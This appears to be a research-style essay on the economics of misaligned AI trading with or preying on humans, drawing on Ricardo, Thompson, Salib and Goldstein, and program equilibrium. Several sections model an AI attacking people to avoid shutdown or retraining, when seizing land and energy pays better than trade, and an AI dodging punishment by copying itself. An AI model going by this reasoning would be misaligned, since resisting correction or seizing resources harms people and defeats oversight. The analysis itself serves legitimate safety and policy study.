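Barnett also explains why wages wouldn't recover. In an economy with only human workers, a wage below subsistence kills some of them, and the shortage of labour pushes the wage back up. If AI can do every job, the lowest sustainable wage depends on how much an AI worker needs to keep running, which in the example above could be 10 units of energy instead of 100. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses, since the formula doesn't predict how fast AI workers will multiply or technology will improve.

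Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about Salib and Goldstein's first condition. Wages hold up unless AI and people compete for something scarce, such as land or energy, in which case wages can fall below what people need. People's income also depends on who owns the AI. Smith assumed that people own the AI systems and collect the profits, but one of his worries was that AI might come to own itself. A misaligned AI that owned its chips would keep the income from them, and people would have to live on their wages and whatever else they still owned.

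### Why people don't trade with ants

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an older argument about ants. People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing to offer, or nothing people couldn't take.

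The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants' work could be worth more to people than the ants' upkeep. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, deliver glue to cracks, keep other insects off crops and check the foundations of a house for rot. People couldn't get most of these services by killing the ants and taking their food. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accept sugar. She thinks $5 would probably be enough to tempt them away from foraging. For that price a colony could plausibly clean the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

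On these figures, ants easily earn their upkeep. Grace argues that the obstacle is communication. People can't tell ants what they want done or offer them something in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a crude deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the kitchen, would help both sides. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

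Grace concedes that people could eventually be less useful to AI than ants would be to people who could talk to them. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI may eventually do everything that people can. She still expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to move out of the way.

Even when an AI and a person can talk, explaining a job takes time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that for many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. This matters most when the AI's time is valuable, which is exactly when it has a reason to hire anyone. In the second row of the table, doing the job itself would take the AI one chip-hour, worth 500 units. If it spends 12 minutes of chip time explaining the job and checking the result, the most it will pay falls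 from 510 to 410. If it spends 50 minutes, the most it will pay is about 93, which is less than the person's upkeep. Once explaining takes as long as doing the job, a higher value for the chip-hour no longer makes hiring more worthwhile, because it raises both costs equally. The AI might avoid this problem by leaving the explaining to a human manager or a cheaper AI.

### Replacing the partner

Besides hiring people or doing the work itself, an AI might eliminate people and trade with a better partner. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that anyone who expects AI to keep people around for the gains from trade is assuming it wouldn't or couldn't do this. People already do something similar when they clear a forest, and the species living in it, to build homes.

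In the example, keeping one person alive for a day takes 100 units of energy. An AI short only of energy could use those units to do ten days' worth of that person's work. If it also had to use 50 units to make chips for each hour of chip use, it could do only one and two-thirds days' worth. If it couldn't get more chips at all, it couldn't use the energy to run even one more copy of itself, so it couldn't build a better partner. The chip shortage that makes the person worth hiring therefore also makes them hard to replace.

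Replacing people also has a cost. Suppose that building the new workers and clearing away the old ones costs 10,000 units, and that the AI can make chip-hours for 50. Keeping the person costs 100 units a day for work the AI could do for 60, so replacing them saves 40 a day and recovers the outlay in 250 days. An AI with plans lasting centuries would probably accept that. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly argues that people might wipe out mosquitoes even if they could trade with them, and suspects that killing people would take an AI less time and fewer resources than getting useful mental work out of them.

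The same calculation applies between AI systems. An older system with goals of its own may be worth replacing if it needs several times as much electricity as a newer one for the same job. The new system will work without wages if it shares its maker's goals, but otherwise it has to be paid and may become a rival. Salib and Goldstein cite Salib's argument that AI systems may have reasons not to copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AI systems a right to reproduce without oversight, because copies could quickly outnumber people and coordinate against them.

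An AI can't replace people in this way unless it gets the energy and land that support them. If people own those things securely, they can still live by working for themselves and each other even if the AI stops buying their labour. The AI could try to buy the land, and people with another way to live might sell. If people wouldn't sell, it would have to take the land by force.

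## When taking pays more than trading

An AI that has no use for people's work may still want their land, energy and chips. The third premise, that each side gets more from trade than from predation, fails badly in the example of hamburgers and cat videos. The AI saves 10 joules by buying a video for two hamburgers, but if it took the 10,000 joules that the human uses to make one video, it could make 500.

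*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* considers how likely success must be for the AI to try to seize the human's energy. Suppose the human can make a hundred videos a day and the world lasts for only one day. The human's energy then comes to 1 million joules, while buying all hundred videos would save the AI 1,000 joules. If the AI would lose only that day's trade by failing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 1,000. The post puts the figure at 1 in 50,000, but that would be right only if the AI stood to lose just the energy for a single video. It would in fact lose its savings from trade, which are enough energy for fifty videos.

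Fighting normally uses energy too. If an attempt uses 500,000 joules, win or lose, the AI needs a chance of success above 50.1 percent. Nearly all of that threshold comes from the energy spent on the fight, and losing the trade adds only a tenth of a percentage point. If the world instead lasts a hundred days and one attempt settles who has the energy for all of them, the fight uses the same amount of energy but the prize is a hundred times larger, so a 0.6 percent chance of success would be enough.

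Countries are seldom this tempted to take rather than trade. As the post points out, hardly any country is better than another at everything, and most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. War also damages the winner, and leaders have to persuade their own public to fight. An AI that could run captured power stations without their staff would have fewer of these reasons not to attack.

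Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), makes the same objection about the Earth's share of the Sun's output, which is about half a billionth. To trade for that light, people would have to use it to make something a superintelligent system valued more than what the system could make with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He also calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A system that cared about people could easily spare this much. A system that didn't care would have no reason to, because giving up even a small amount of energy would leave it with slightly less.

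He adds that Ricardo's theorem never implied that Europeans would do best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that Europeans could indeed get richer through peaceful trade, as the theorem implies, though they might get richer still by taking the land. A conqueror may even take both the land and the labour, as in the post's example of a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator would still put the Portuguese to work wherever they had a comparative advantage, because that produces the most wine and cloth in total, but he would decide how much of it they got.

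### Spending on weapons

So far the human has done nothing to resist. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied what happens when agents without secure property must divide their effort between producing things and arming themselves.

In a simple version, two equal agents have 100 units of effort each. A unit of effort makes either one unit of output or one weapon. All the output goes into a pool, which the agents divide in proportion to their weapons. If one agent makes a weapons and its rival makes b, then:

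agent's income = a/(a + b) × (200 − a − b)

The fraction is the agent's share of the pool, and the expression in brackets is the size of the pool. Each extra weapon increases the share but shrinks the pool by one unit. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the number of weapons that earns the agent the most:

a = √(200b) − b

| Rival's weapons | Agent's best number of weapons | Agent's income |
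|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 162 |
| 18 | 42 | 98 |
| 42 | about 50 | 59 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

If one agent makes 2 weapons, the other's best reply is to make 18. The best reply to 18 is 42, and the best reply to 42 is almost 50. Once both have 50, neither gains by changing its number alone, so this is an equilibrium. Each agent now puts half its effort into weapons, and the pool has fallen from 200 to 100 without a fight. With no weapons, each would have had 100 instead of 50, but that isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that made a single weapon would take the whole pool of 199.

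The loss is this large because all the output is open to seizure. Suppose each agent can lock away most of its output, so that only a fraction f goes into the pool. By the same calculation, each agent then puts a fraction f/2 of its effort into weapons in equilibrium. If a fifth of the output is exposed, each agent spends 10 units on weapons and ends up with 90. Locks, encryption and working courts can therefore make both sides richer even if nobody attempts a theft.

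Higher productivity doesn't make an agent stronger here. Suppose an AI can make four units of output with each unit of effort, but its weapons are no better than a human's. The AI gives up four units of output for every weapon it makes, while the human gives up only one, so the human arms more heavily. In equilibrium the human makes about 83 weapons and the AI about 42, and the human takes two-thirds of the pool. Hirshleifer called such results the paradox of power. The AI ends up with 83 units. It could have made 400 if its property were secure, so it would gain a lot from an agreement that protected both sides' property.

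Now suppose the AI is no more productive than the human, but each of its weapons counts for four of the human's. The AI then takes two-thirds of the pool. The split therefore depends on how the AI's lead in fighting compares with its lead in production. An AI that became much better at both would have no special reason to prefer either.

The model divides output anew each round, so it leaves out an attack that permanently eliminates the other side. It also assumes that the weaker side can always win something by arming. If an AI were so strong that arming against it was useless, people's safety would depend on what the AI gained by not attacking them.

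### An AI too strong to fight

Thompson models this less equal situation with an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson then varies what people can do to protect themselves.

| People's situation | Best result Thompson finds | Does the AI pay people? |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | The AI buys zinc | Yes |
| They can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI | The AI takes a moderate share | No |
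| They can neither punish theft nor leave | The AI taxes them | No |
| The AI has only one chance to take from them | The AI pays in advance | Yes |

When people can punish theft, the AI first decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish it. They might fine it, cap its electricity, cut off its internet access or keep a deposit it had posted for good behaviour. Suppose stealing is worth 100 to the AI if it goes unpunished, buying is worth 40, and being punished leaves it at −50. The AI will buy if it expects punishment. But people will punish theft only if that leaves them better off than tolerating it. If the theft harms them by 80 and punishing it harms them by 30, they will punish it. If punishing it harms them by 90, they will tolerate the theft, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

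A threat is credible only if its maker would still have reason to carry it out when the time came. Making the punishment harsher for the AI therefore doesn't help if people would lose too much by imposing it. Thompson notes that people may sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. If punishing the AI would again make them lose 30, they would let a theft that harmed them by 10 go unpunished, and an AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. People who expected many more thefts would have a stronger reason to punish the first.

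Next, Thompson supposes there are several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area and too strong for any government to punish. People can't stop the local AI from taking their zinc, but if it takes everything, they can move part of their productive capacity to a rival's area, and the local AI will have less to take later. A patient AI therefore takes a moderate share and leaves people enough to make staying worthwhile.

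This works only if the rival would take less. Thompson assumes it would, suggesting that it might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People also have to be able to take what the AI values with them when they leave. Programmers take their skills, but miners can't take a copper mine, so an AI that wants the mine loses little when they go. The protection would also fail if the AIs colluded.

### The ruler with a stake in output

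If people can neither punish the AI nor leave, its own interest in their future output may still restrain it. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, while one who settles there can get more in the long run by leaving the villagers enough to plant next year's crop. Olson called the settled bandit's stake in the village's output an encompassing interest.

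Thompson compares two policies for an AI ruler. It can take a tax T every year, or it can seize everything now for a haul of S and get only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing. The choice depends on the ruler's discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one year later. A payoff two years away has weight δ², and so on. Adding up all the years gives these totals:

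value of taxing = T/(1 − δ)

value of stealing = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the ruler gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The denominator is how far the ruler's income falls after the first year if it steals. If the first haul is 100, the tax is 30 and the yield in each later year after stealing is 10, the discount factor must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

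| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 123 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 |

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan and its owner can back it up. But an AI that survives in a backup might still lose the territory it had been taxing, and that risk lowers its discount factor. If an AI ruler had a 30 percent chance each year of being shut down or overthrown, its discount factor could be no higher than 0.7, and on these numbers it would steal.

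A patient ruler can still set a heavy tax. Suppose people would make 100 units with no tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces that by one unit. A tax of 30 percent brings in 21 units (30 percent of 70), and so does a tax of 70 percent. The ruler gets the most at 50 percent, when it takes 25 units and people keep 25. Thompson adds that a ruler might get more by limiting itself, perhaps with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people produce more when they trust they will keep the rest.

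### When the ruler does better without its subjects

This argument depends on T being greater than s. Thompson assumes it is, because the yield after stealing comes only from what discouraged people go on producing. But an AI that seizes a mine, a power station or farmland may be able to run it. If so, s also has to include what the AI itself can make with them.

With a first haul of 100 and a tax of 30, the result changes as follows.

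| Yearly yield after stealing | Discount factor needed for taxing to pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 30 or more | none is high enough |

Once the stolen resources yield as much as the tax, stealing brings in more in the first year and at least as much in every later year, so even a perfectly patient AI would steal them immediately.

Patience can also make seizure more attractive. Suppose an AI can collect a tax of 30 units every year, or seize everything, which loses it 200 units in the first year and gains it 40 a year after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 160, so the AI taxes. With a discount factor of 0.99, taxing is worth 3,000 and seizing 3,760, so it seizes. The more patient AI gives later years enough weight for the extra 10 units a year to outweigh the first-year loss.

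In the example of hamburgers and cat videos, the human makes one video with energy that the AI could use to make 500. A tax can't bring in more than that one video, so T is far below s. T can exceed s only if people, after covering their own upkeep, get more out of their resources than the AI would. That could be true while an AI with few chips or robots needed people to run the factories and power stations, but not once it could run them itself using fewer resources.

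Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But an AI that could make better use of people's resources than they could might seize everything even if it were as patient as Thompson hopes.

Even if the condition holds, an AI that taxes people in this way is preying on them rather than trading with them, and the only limit is its interest in next year's output. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery. He argues that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if this raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. But people who became too old or ill to work would have no such protection.

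People in this position would also have strong reasons to hide their output, sabotage the ruler or rebel. Thompson leaves out these responses by giving people no choices once they can't escape. Allowing for them would lower both the tax and the yield after stealing, so it could make the ruler either more or less likely to steal.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, people can again choose whether to produce a surplus. The AI now has only one opportunity to take from them, so it has no stake in their future output. Thompson borrows the solution from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Stronger traders gave weaker producers goods on credit, and the producers paid later with their own output, which couldn't be stolen before it was made.

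Suppose stealing a large stock of zinc is worth 100 to the AI, buying zinc is worth 40, ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 30, and stealing from people who have only enough for themselves is worth 5. If people build up a large stock, the AI steals it. If they make only what they need, the AI would rather ignore them than rob them. But paying now for zinc that people will make later is at least as good as ignoring them if the AI values the later delivery at 30 or more. Since the zinc is worth 40 when it arrives, the discount factor for the wait must be at least 30/40, or 0.75.

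People then get their best payoff in the whole model, the same as when they could punish theft. An AI with no long-term interest in people pays them, while a permanent ruler pays nothing, because Thompson lets people refuse to produce only in the last case. If the ruler's subjects could also refuse, the ruler might have to pay them too.

Either side could also break the deal once the AI has paid in advance. Thompson says that people will always keep their promise, because otherwise the AI will take what little they have, but this ignores the effort the work takes. If people value the effort of making the zinc at 20 and the AI can take only 10 from them, they gain by keeping the advance and making nothing. The AI could cheat by waiting for the zinc and then taking back its payment. People would be safer if it paid in something it couldn't recover, such as food they had already eaten or the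 formula for a vaccine.

Refusing to work also doesn't protect miners if the AI wants the ore more than their labour. It doesn't help much either if the AI can threaten people until they work, which *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* predicts a superintelligence could do.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But an AI that wants nothing from people is hard to bribe. If it did want something, we would again have to ask why it shouldn't simply take it.

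### Settlers and Native Americans

North American history includes a great deal of both trade and seizure, often between the same peoples. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) uses an economic model to explain why one gave way to the other. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, settlers and tribes with rival claims to land first had to decide whether to press them. If both did, they then had to decide whether to negotiate or fight.

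The underlying idea is that groups take or trade depending on which promises the greater net benefit. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* uses it to explain how Native nations dealt with one another, as an alternative to explanations based on culture.

Negotiation over Native land was common at first. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. An article from the Independent Institute cites Anderson and McChesney's finding that negotiation was the main way of acquiring Native land in Thomas Jefferson's time, and reports that payments for it had reached about $800 million by the twentieth century.

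Jefferson gave cost as one reason for the policy. In 1792 he wrote that a war to please a few intruders on Native land could cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. The United States then had little money and no large army, and the Native nations were formidable opponents.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the later change to the growth of the standing army. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A federal army spread the cost over all taxpayers, while the settlers still got the land. It also created officers whose careers and budgets depended on wars. The American Conservative quotes General Sherman complaining in 1866 that he could see no decent excuse for an Indian war. The same article gives a second reason for the change. Land claims were harder to establish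 on the Great Plains, where many peoples followed the bison, and land was difficult to buy when it was unclear who could sell it.

An army that makes fighting less costly for settlers can reduce what the weaker side gets for its land long before the settlers stop buying. As a rough illustration, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to them. If they would win a fight for it half the time, at a cost to themselves of 30, fighting is worth 20 to them, so they will pay up to 80 for the land instead. If an army raises their chance of winning to 90% and lowers their own cost to 5, fighting is worth 85, and they will pay no more than 15.

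Anderson later tried to measure the army's effect. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports that in Anderson's regression analysis, the Mexican War raised the number of battles by almost 11 a year and the Civil War raised it by about 25. The timing fits the explanation, but two jumps in the number of battles can't separate the army's effect from the many other changes in those years. The Mexican War brought the United States into contact with many more Native nations, and railways later carried settlers onto the Plains. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870.

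Treaty counts can also mislead as a measure of trade, because a treaty wasn't always a voluntary sale. In 1835, at New Echota, a small group of Cherokee signed away the nation's land in Georgia. The Cherokee Nation rejected the treaty as invalid, and the army forced its people west along the Trail of Tears. The end of treaties also had a partly legal cause, since Congress stopped making them with Native nations in 1871.

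Yudkowsky's example is therefore right about the land, though it leaves out decades in which settlers and the federal government found buying cheaper than fighting. It also leaves out the fur trade, which was profitable for Europeans and depended on Native hunters and trappers. Driving them away would have cut off the supply of furs, so the traders had a stake in their partners' output, much as Olson's ruler has a stake in his subjects' output. Farmers who wanted the land, by contrast, could grow as much on it after its owners had gone.

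## What makes both sides keep a bargain

Two sides that prefer trading to fighting can still fail to trade if each expects the other to cheat. The fourth premise is that both sides will keep a bargain. Salib and Goldstein show why this is difficult with the sale described earlier, in which the buyer values the goods more than the seller does.

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
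| Buyer pays | 3 each | Buyer 0, seller 5 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | Buyer 5, seller 0 | 1 each |

Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, as in the swap of a video for hamburgers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so no sale takes place. Handing over goods and money at the same moment would solve this only for simple swaps. If an AI is to design a vaccine in return for computing time, one side has to go first.

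Whoever goes first needs a credible commitment, a promise that the other side will still have reason to keep.

### Trading again tomorrow

The prospect of more trade can supply that reason. Suppose the same buyer and seller meet every day, and each keeps every bargain until the other cheats, then never trades with the cheat again. If d is the discount factor from one day to the next, a trader compares two totals:

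value of honest trade = 3/(1 − d)

value of cheating = 5 + d/(1 − d)

The cheat gets 5 today and 1 on every later day. Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d (both totals multiplied by 1 − d), so d must be at least 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of honest trade | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Most traders who meet daily would pass this test easily. But an AI with a 60 percent chance of being replaced by a newer model before the next trade has a discount factor of at most 0.4, so it would do better by cheating.

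The size of each exchange matters too. If cheating on one large delivery brought in 21 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, d would have to be at least 0.9. Two sides that don't trust each other much can therefore start by breaking a large deal into small ones.

Repeated trade can fail to keep even patient traders honest. If both know which trade will be the last, neither has a reason to honour it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating on the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade. The threat of punishment also works only if each side can notice cheating and recognise the cheat when they meet again. An AI system that could return under another name, or send a copy of itself, might escape punishment.

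### When either side can attack

Salib and Goldstein worry more about one side ending the relationship by force than about cheating, which loses the victim one sale. In their main model, humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals counts as a human attack. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

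| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores humans | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

The payoffs have the same pattern as in the sale, so each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The AI's owner wants to replace it because it uses expensive computers for something the owner doesn't want. The AI wants to prevent this because it can't achieve its goal once it's shut down. Neither can safely launch a partial attack, since a weakened opponent might recover and retaliate.

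The numbers are invented, but their order reflects assumptions about conflict. A side that attacks alone does better than it would in peace, a side that is attacked and doesn't fight back does worst, and attacks by both sides destroy more than an attack by one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

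Threatening the AI with fines or other punishments wouldn't help in this model, because the AI already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed isn't enough

People could instead promise not to delete the AI or change its goals, while still making it work mostly for them. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this arrangement, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting humans who are ready for it, and humans would get only 3,000 by ignoring the AI instead of exploiting it. So peace is an equilibrium with these payoffs.

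This peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone instead, the AI could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by leaving them alone too.

This arrangement is also fragile because it depends on how much there is to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so the total must exceed 4,000. The total is 5,000 in the original model, but Salib and Goldstein then suppose that attacking a passive opponent involves greater losses and yields only 3,999. The game without rights is still a prisoner's dilemma, but there is now too little to satisfy both sides.

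The promise is also hard to believe, because any improvement in the AI's treatment leaves less for humans. If the AI expects humans to withdraw the protection when it becomes inconvenient, its incentives are the same as in the original game, and it should attack.

### How contracts change the choice

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, a right that people would also gain from preserving. A contract to keep the peace wouldn't work, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce a contract to supply a vaccine in exchange for a set amount of computing time.

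In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, if one side cheats, each side ends up with a payoff of 2 after damages and legal costs. Cheating an honest partner now yields 2 instead of 3, so both sides keep the bargain.

The AI also needs the right to own property, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue for harm (a tort right). If people could destroy an AI whenever they liked, their offers to it would be closer to threats. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI without these rights to merchants in Portugal under the Inquisition, which could seize the assets of those it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

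With these rights in place, the two sides can trade repeatedly, and each trade earns each side a payoff of 3. An attack ends all trade and gives the attacker 5,000 if the other side is unprepared. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that lasting trade is worth more to both sides than conquest, so both have a reason to respect the contracts that make it possible.

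Studies of human conflict give this some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But all these cases involved people trading with other people, whose labour they couldn't replace by running more software.

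### How patient both sides must be

The comparison with 1,667 trades wrongly counts the trades an agent has already made as a benefit of peace. An attacker would normally keep what it had earned from them.

This affects the proof in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, which uses smaller numbers and three rounds. Each trade adds 4 to a side's total, while attacking an unprepared opponent leaves the attacker with a total of 10. After two trades each side has 8. A third trade would bring it to 12, so attacking and ending with 10 seems worse. But if the attacker kept its 8 and won another 10, it would finish with 18, which is more than it would get by trading.

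An agent deciding whether to attack should therefore consider only the trades still to come. If there is no last trade and later payoffs count in full, the total value of those trades is unlimited, so peace is the better choice. Salib and Goldstein require that the number of trades not be fixed in advance, but they leave out discounting because, they say, it would generally only increase the number of trades needed.

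If future gains are discounted, even an endless series of trades can be worth less than an attack. When each trade is worth 3 and the discount factor is d, the whole series is worth 3/(1 − d). If d is 0.999, that comes to 3,000, which is less than an attack worth 5,000. Trade is worth more than the attack only if d is above 0.9994.

How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade.

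| Time between trades | Most an agent can discount the future per year |
|---|---|
| A day | about 20% |
| A week | about 3% |
| A month | about 0.7% |
| A year | 0.06% |

An agent that discounts by 20 percent a year gives a payoff a year from now 80 percent of the weight it would give the same payoff today. Even a fairly impatient agent might keep the peace if it traded daily. If it traded only once a year, it would have to be extraordinarily patient and almost certain that both it and its partner would survive, since even a one percent yearly risk of shutdown would be enough to make it break the peace.

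Trading more often helps only if each trade is still worth 3. Splitting one yearly contract into 365 daily ones makes each easier to enforce, but it doesn't make the year's trade more valuable. Whether an agent does better by trading than by attacking depends on how the yearly gain from trade compares with the prize for attacking. An agent that discounts by 5 percent a year needs trade worth at least 5 percent of the prize every year, or 250 for a prize of 5,000. The gain from hiring humans for a few odd jobs would hardly be enough if the prize were control of the world's power stations and chip factories.

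People could also try to make the prize smaller. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over. This might badly damage the AI's plans but do much less harm to people, who mostly use other chips. If it halved the prize to 2,500, daily traders could discount the future by about 35 percent a year and still prefer peace. But people would have to protect the system from sabotage and accidental activation.

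### Why both sides might still attack

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, an agent that expects an attack does better to attack too. In Salib and Goldstein's final model, an agent whose counterpart attacks gets 0 if it tries to trade and 1,000 if it attacks too. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium. The game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it is confident enough that the other will.

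How confident it needs to be depends on the value of lasting trade, V. If the other side cooperates with probability p, then:

expected value of cooperating = pV

expected value of attacking = 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good as attacking when p, the probability that the other agent will cooperate, is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). If V is 5,001, just above the prize for attacking, an agent must be at least 99.9 percent sure that the other will cooperate. If V is 6,000, it must be at least 50 percent sure.

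Combining this with discounting gives a fuller test. The table assumes that the two sides trade daily and gain 3 each time.

| Yearly discounting | Value of lasting trade | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 21,300 | 6% |
| 10% | about 10,400 | 16% |
| 15% | about 6,700 | 37% |
| 19% | about 5,200 | 83% |

A patient agent can cooperate even if it thinks the other side will probably attack, because the gain from lasting peace is so large. An agent near the 20 percent limit has to be nearly sure that the other side will cooperate.

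Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible but argue that rational players would choose to cooperate. One standard they use is risk dominance, which in a game like this favours whichever choice does better if the other side is equally likely to cooperate or attack. By that standard V has to exceed 6,000, so a V just over 5,000 isn't enough. With the numbers in their appendix, the two choices tie, because at even odds cooperating is worth 6 (half of 12) and attacking is also worth 6 (half of 10 plus half of 2).

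Their better argument is that the law could change expectations. If people granted AI systems rights while the systems were still too weak to threaten anyone, people would give up the chance to take everything the systems produced. A government that planned to attack later would have less reason to make that sacrifice, so a stronger AI might take the grant as evidence that people meant to cooperate. This would raise the probability p in the formula without changing any payoff.

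Rights would also give AI systems something to lose. Courts could fine an AI that owned property or bar it from certain kinds of business, matching the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to enforce duties on AI systems, such as not buying weapons and not improving themselves without human oversight.

### Whether people would respect the contracts

In the model, "humans" are a single player that wants the best long-run result for everybody, but in reality companies, courts and governments would make the decisions. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI company benefits from replacing a misaligned system, while much of the danger from the system's response falls on other people. The company might therefore break a bargain that humanity as a whole would want to keep. Contract law is meant to prevent this, but it works only if courts enforce it against the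 company and lawmakers don't change it.

Once AI systems had accumulated a lot of wealth, a legislature might be tempted to confiscate it. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the government expects to gain in the future. A government would have good reason to respect AI systems' property if it expected them to keep producing new medicines, but might not if it thought they had already made their best discoveries.

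Companies also have to want to build such systems, and an AI that keeps its earnings may be worth less to its maker than one that hands them over. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems with rights, whether those rights would lead to war, and why reputation might not be enough to enforce bargains. Neighbours in small communities often keep their promises to protect their good name, but Salib and Goldstein think an economy full of AI systems would involve too many strangers for reputation to replace formal law.

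They also concede that their argument fails if human work loses all its value, or if an AI is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. A weaker AI, they add, might use its earnings to become that strong, so contract rights might only postpone a conflict and make it worse. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which discusses similar rights for AI systems that ask for autonomy, also acknowledges that the idea appears risky.

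### Programs that read each other

Software may be able to make commitments that people can't, because one program can sometimes read another before deciding what to do. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a game in which each player writes a program to choose their move, and each program can read the other's text.

Suppose the buyer and the seller both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the bargain. Otherwise, cheat." The two programs match, so both keep the bargain and each gets 3. If the buyer submits anything else, the seller's program cheats and the buyer gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so honest trade is an equilibrium even if the two never meet again and no court exists.

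Requiring an exact match is brittle because a program with one extra space, or one written in another language, would fail the test even if it behaved identically. A more flexible program would try to predict what the other will do. But if each program does this by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

*Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs. One program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

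Two copies of this program cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever, if they can search through long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof that both copies will cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. As long as the system proves only true statements, a cheat can't exploit the program, because there is no proof that the cheat will cooperate.

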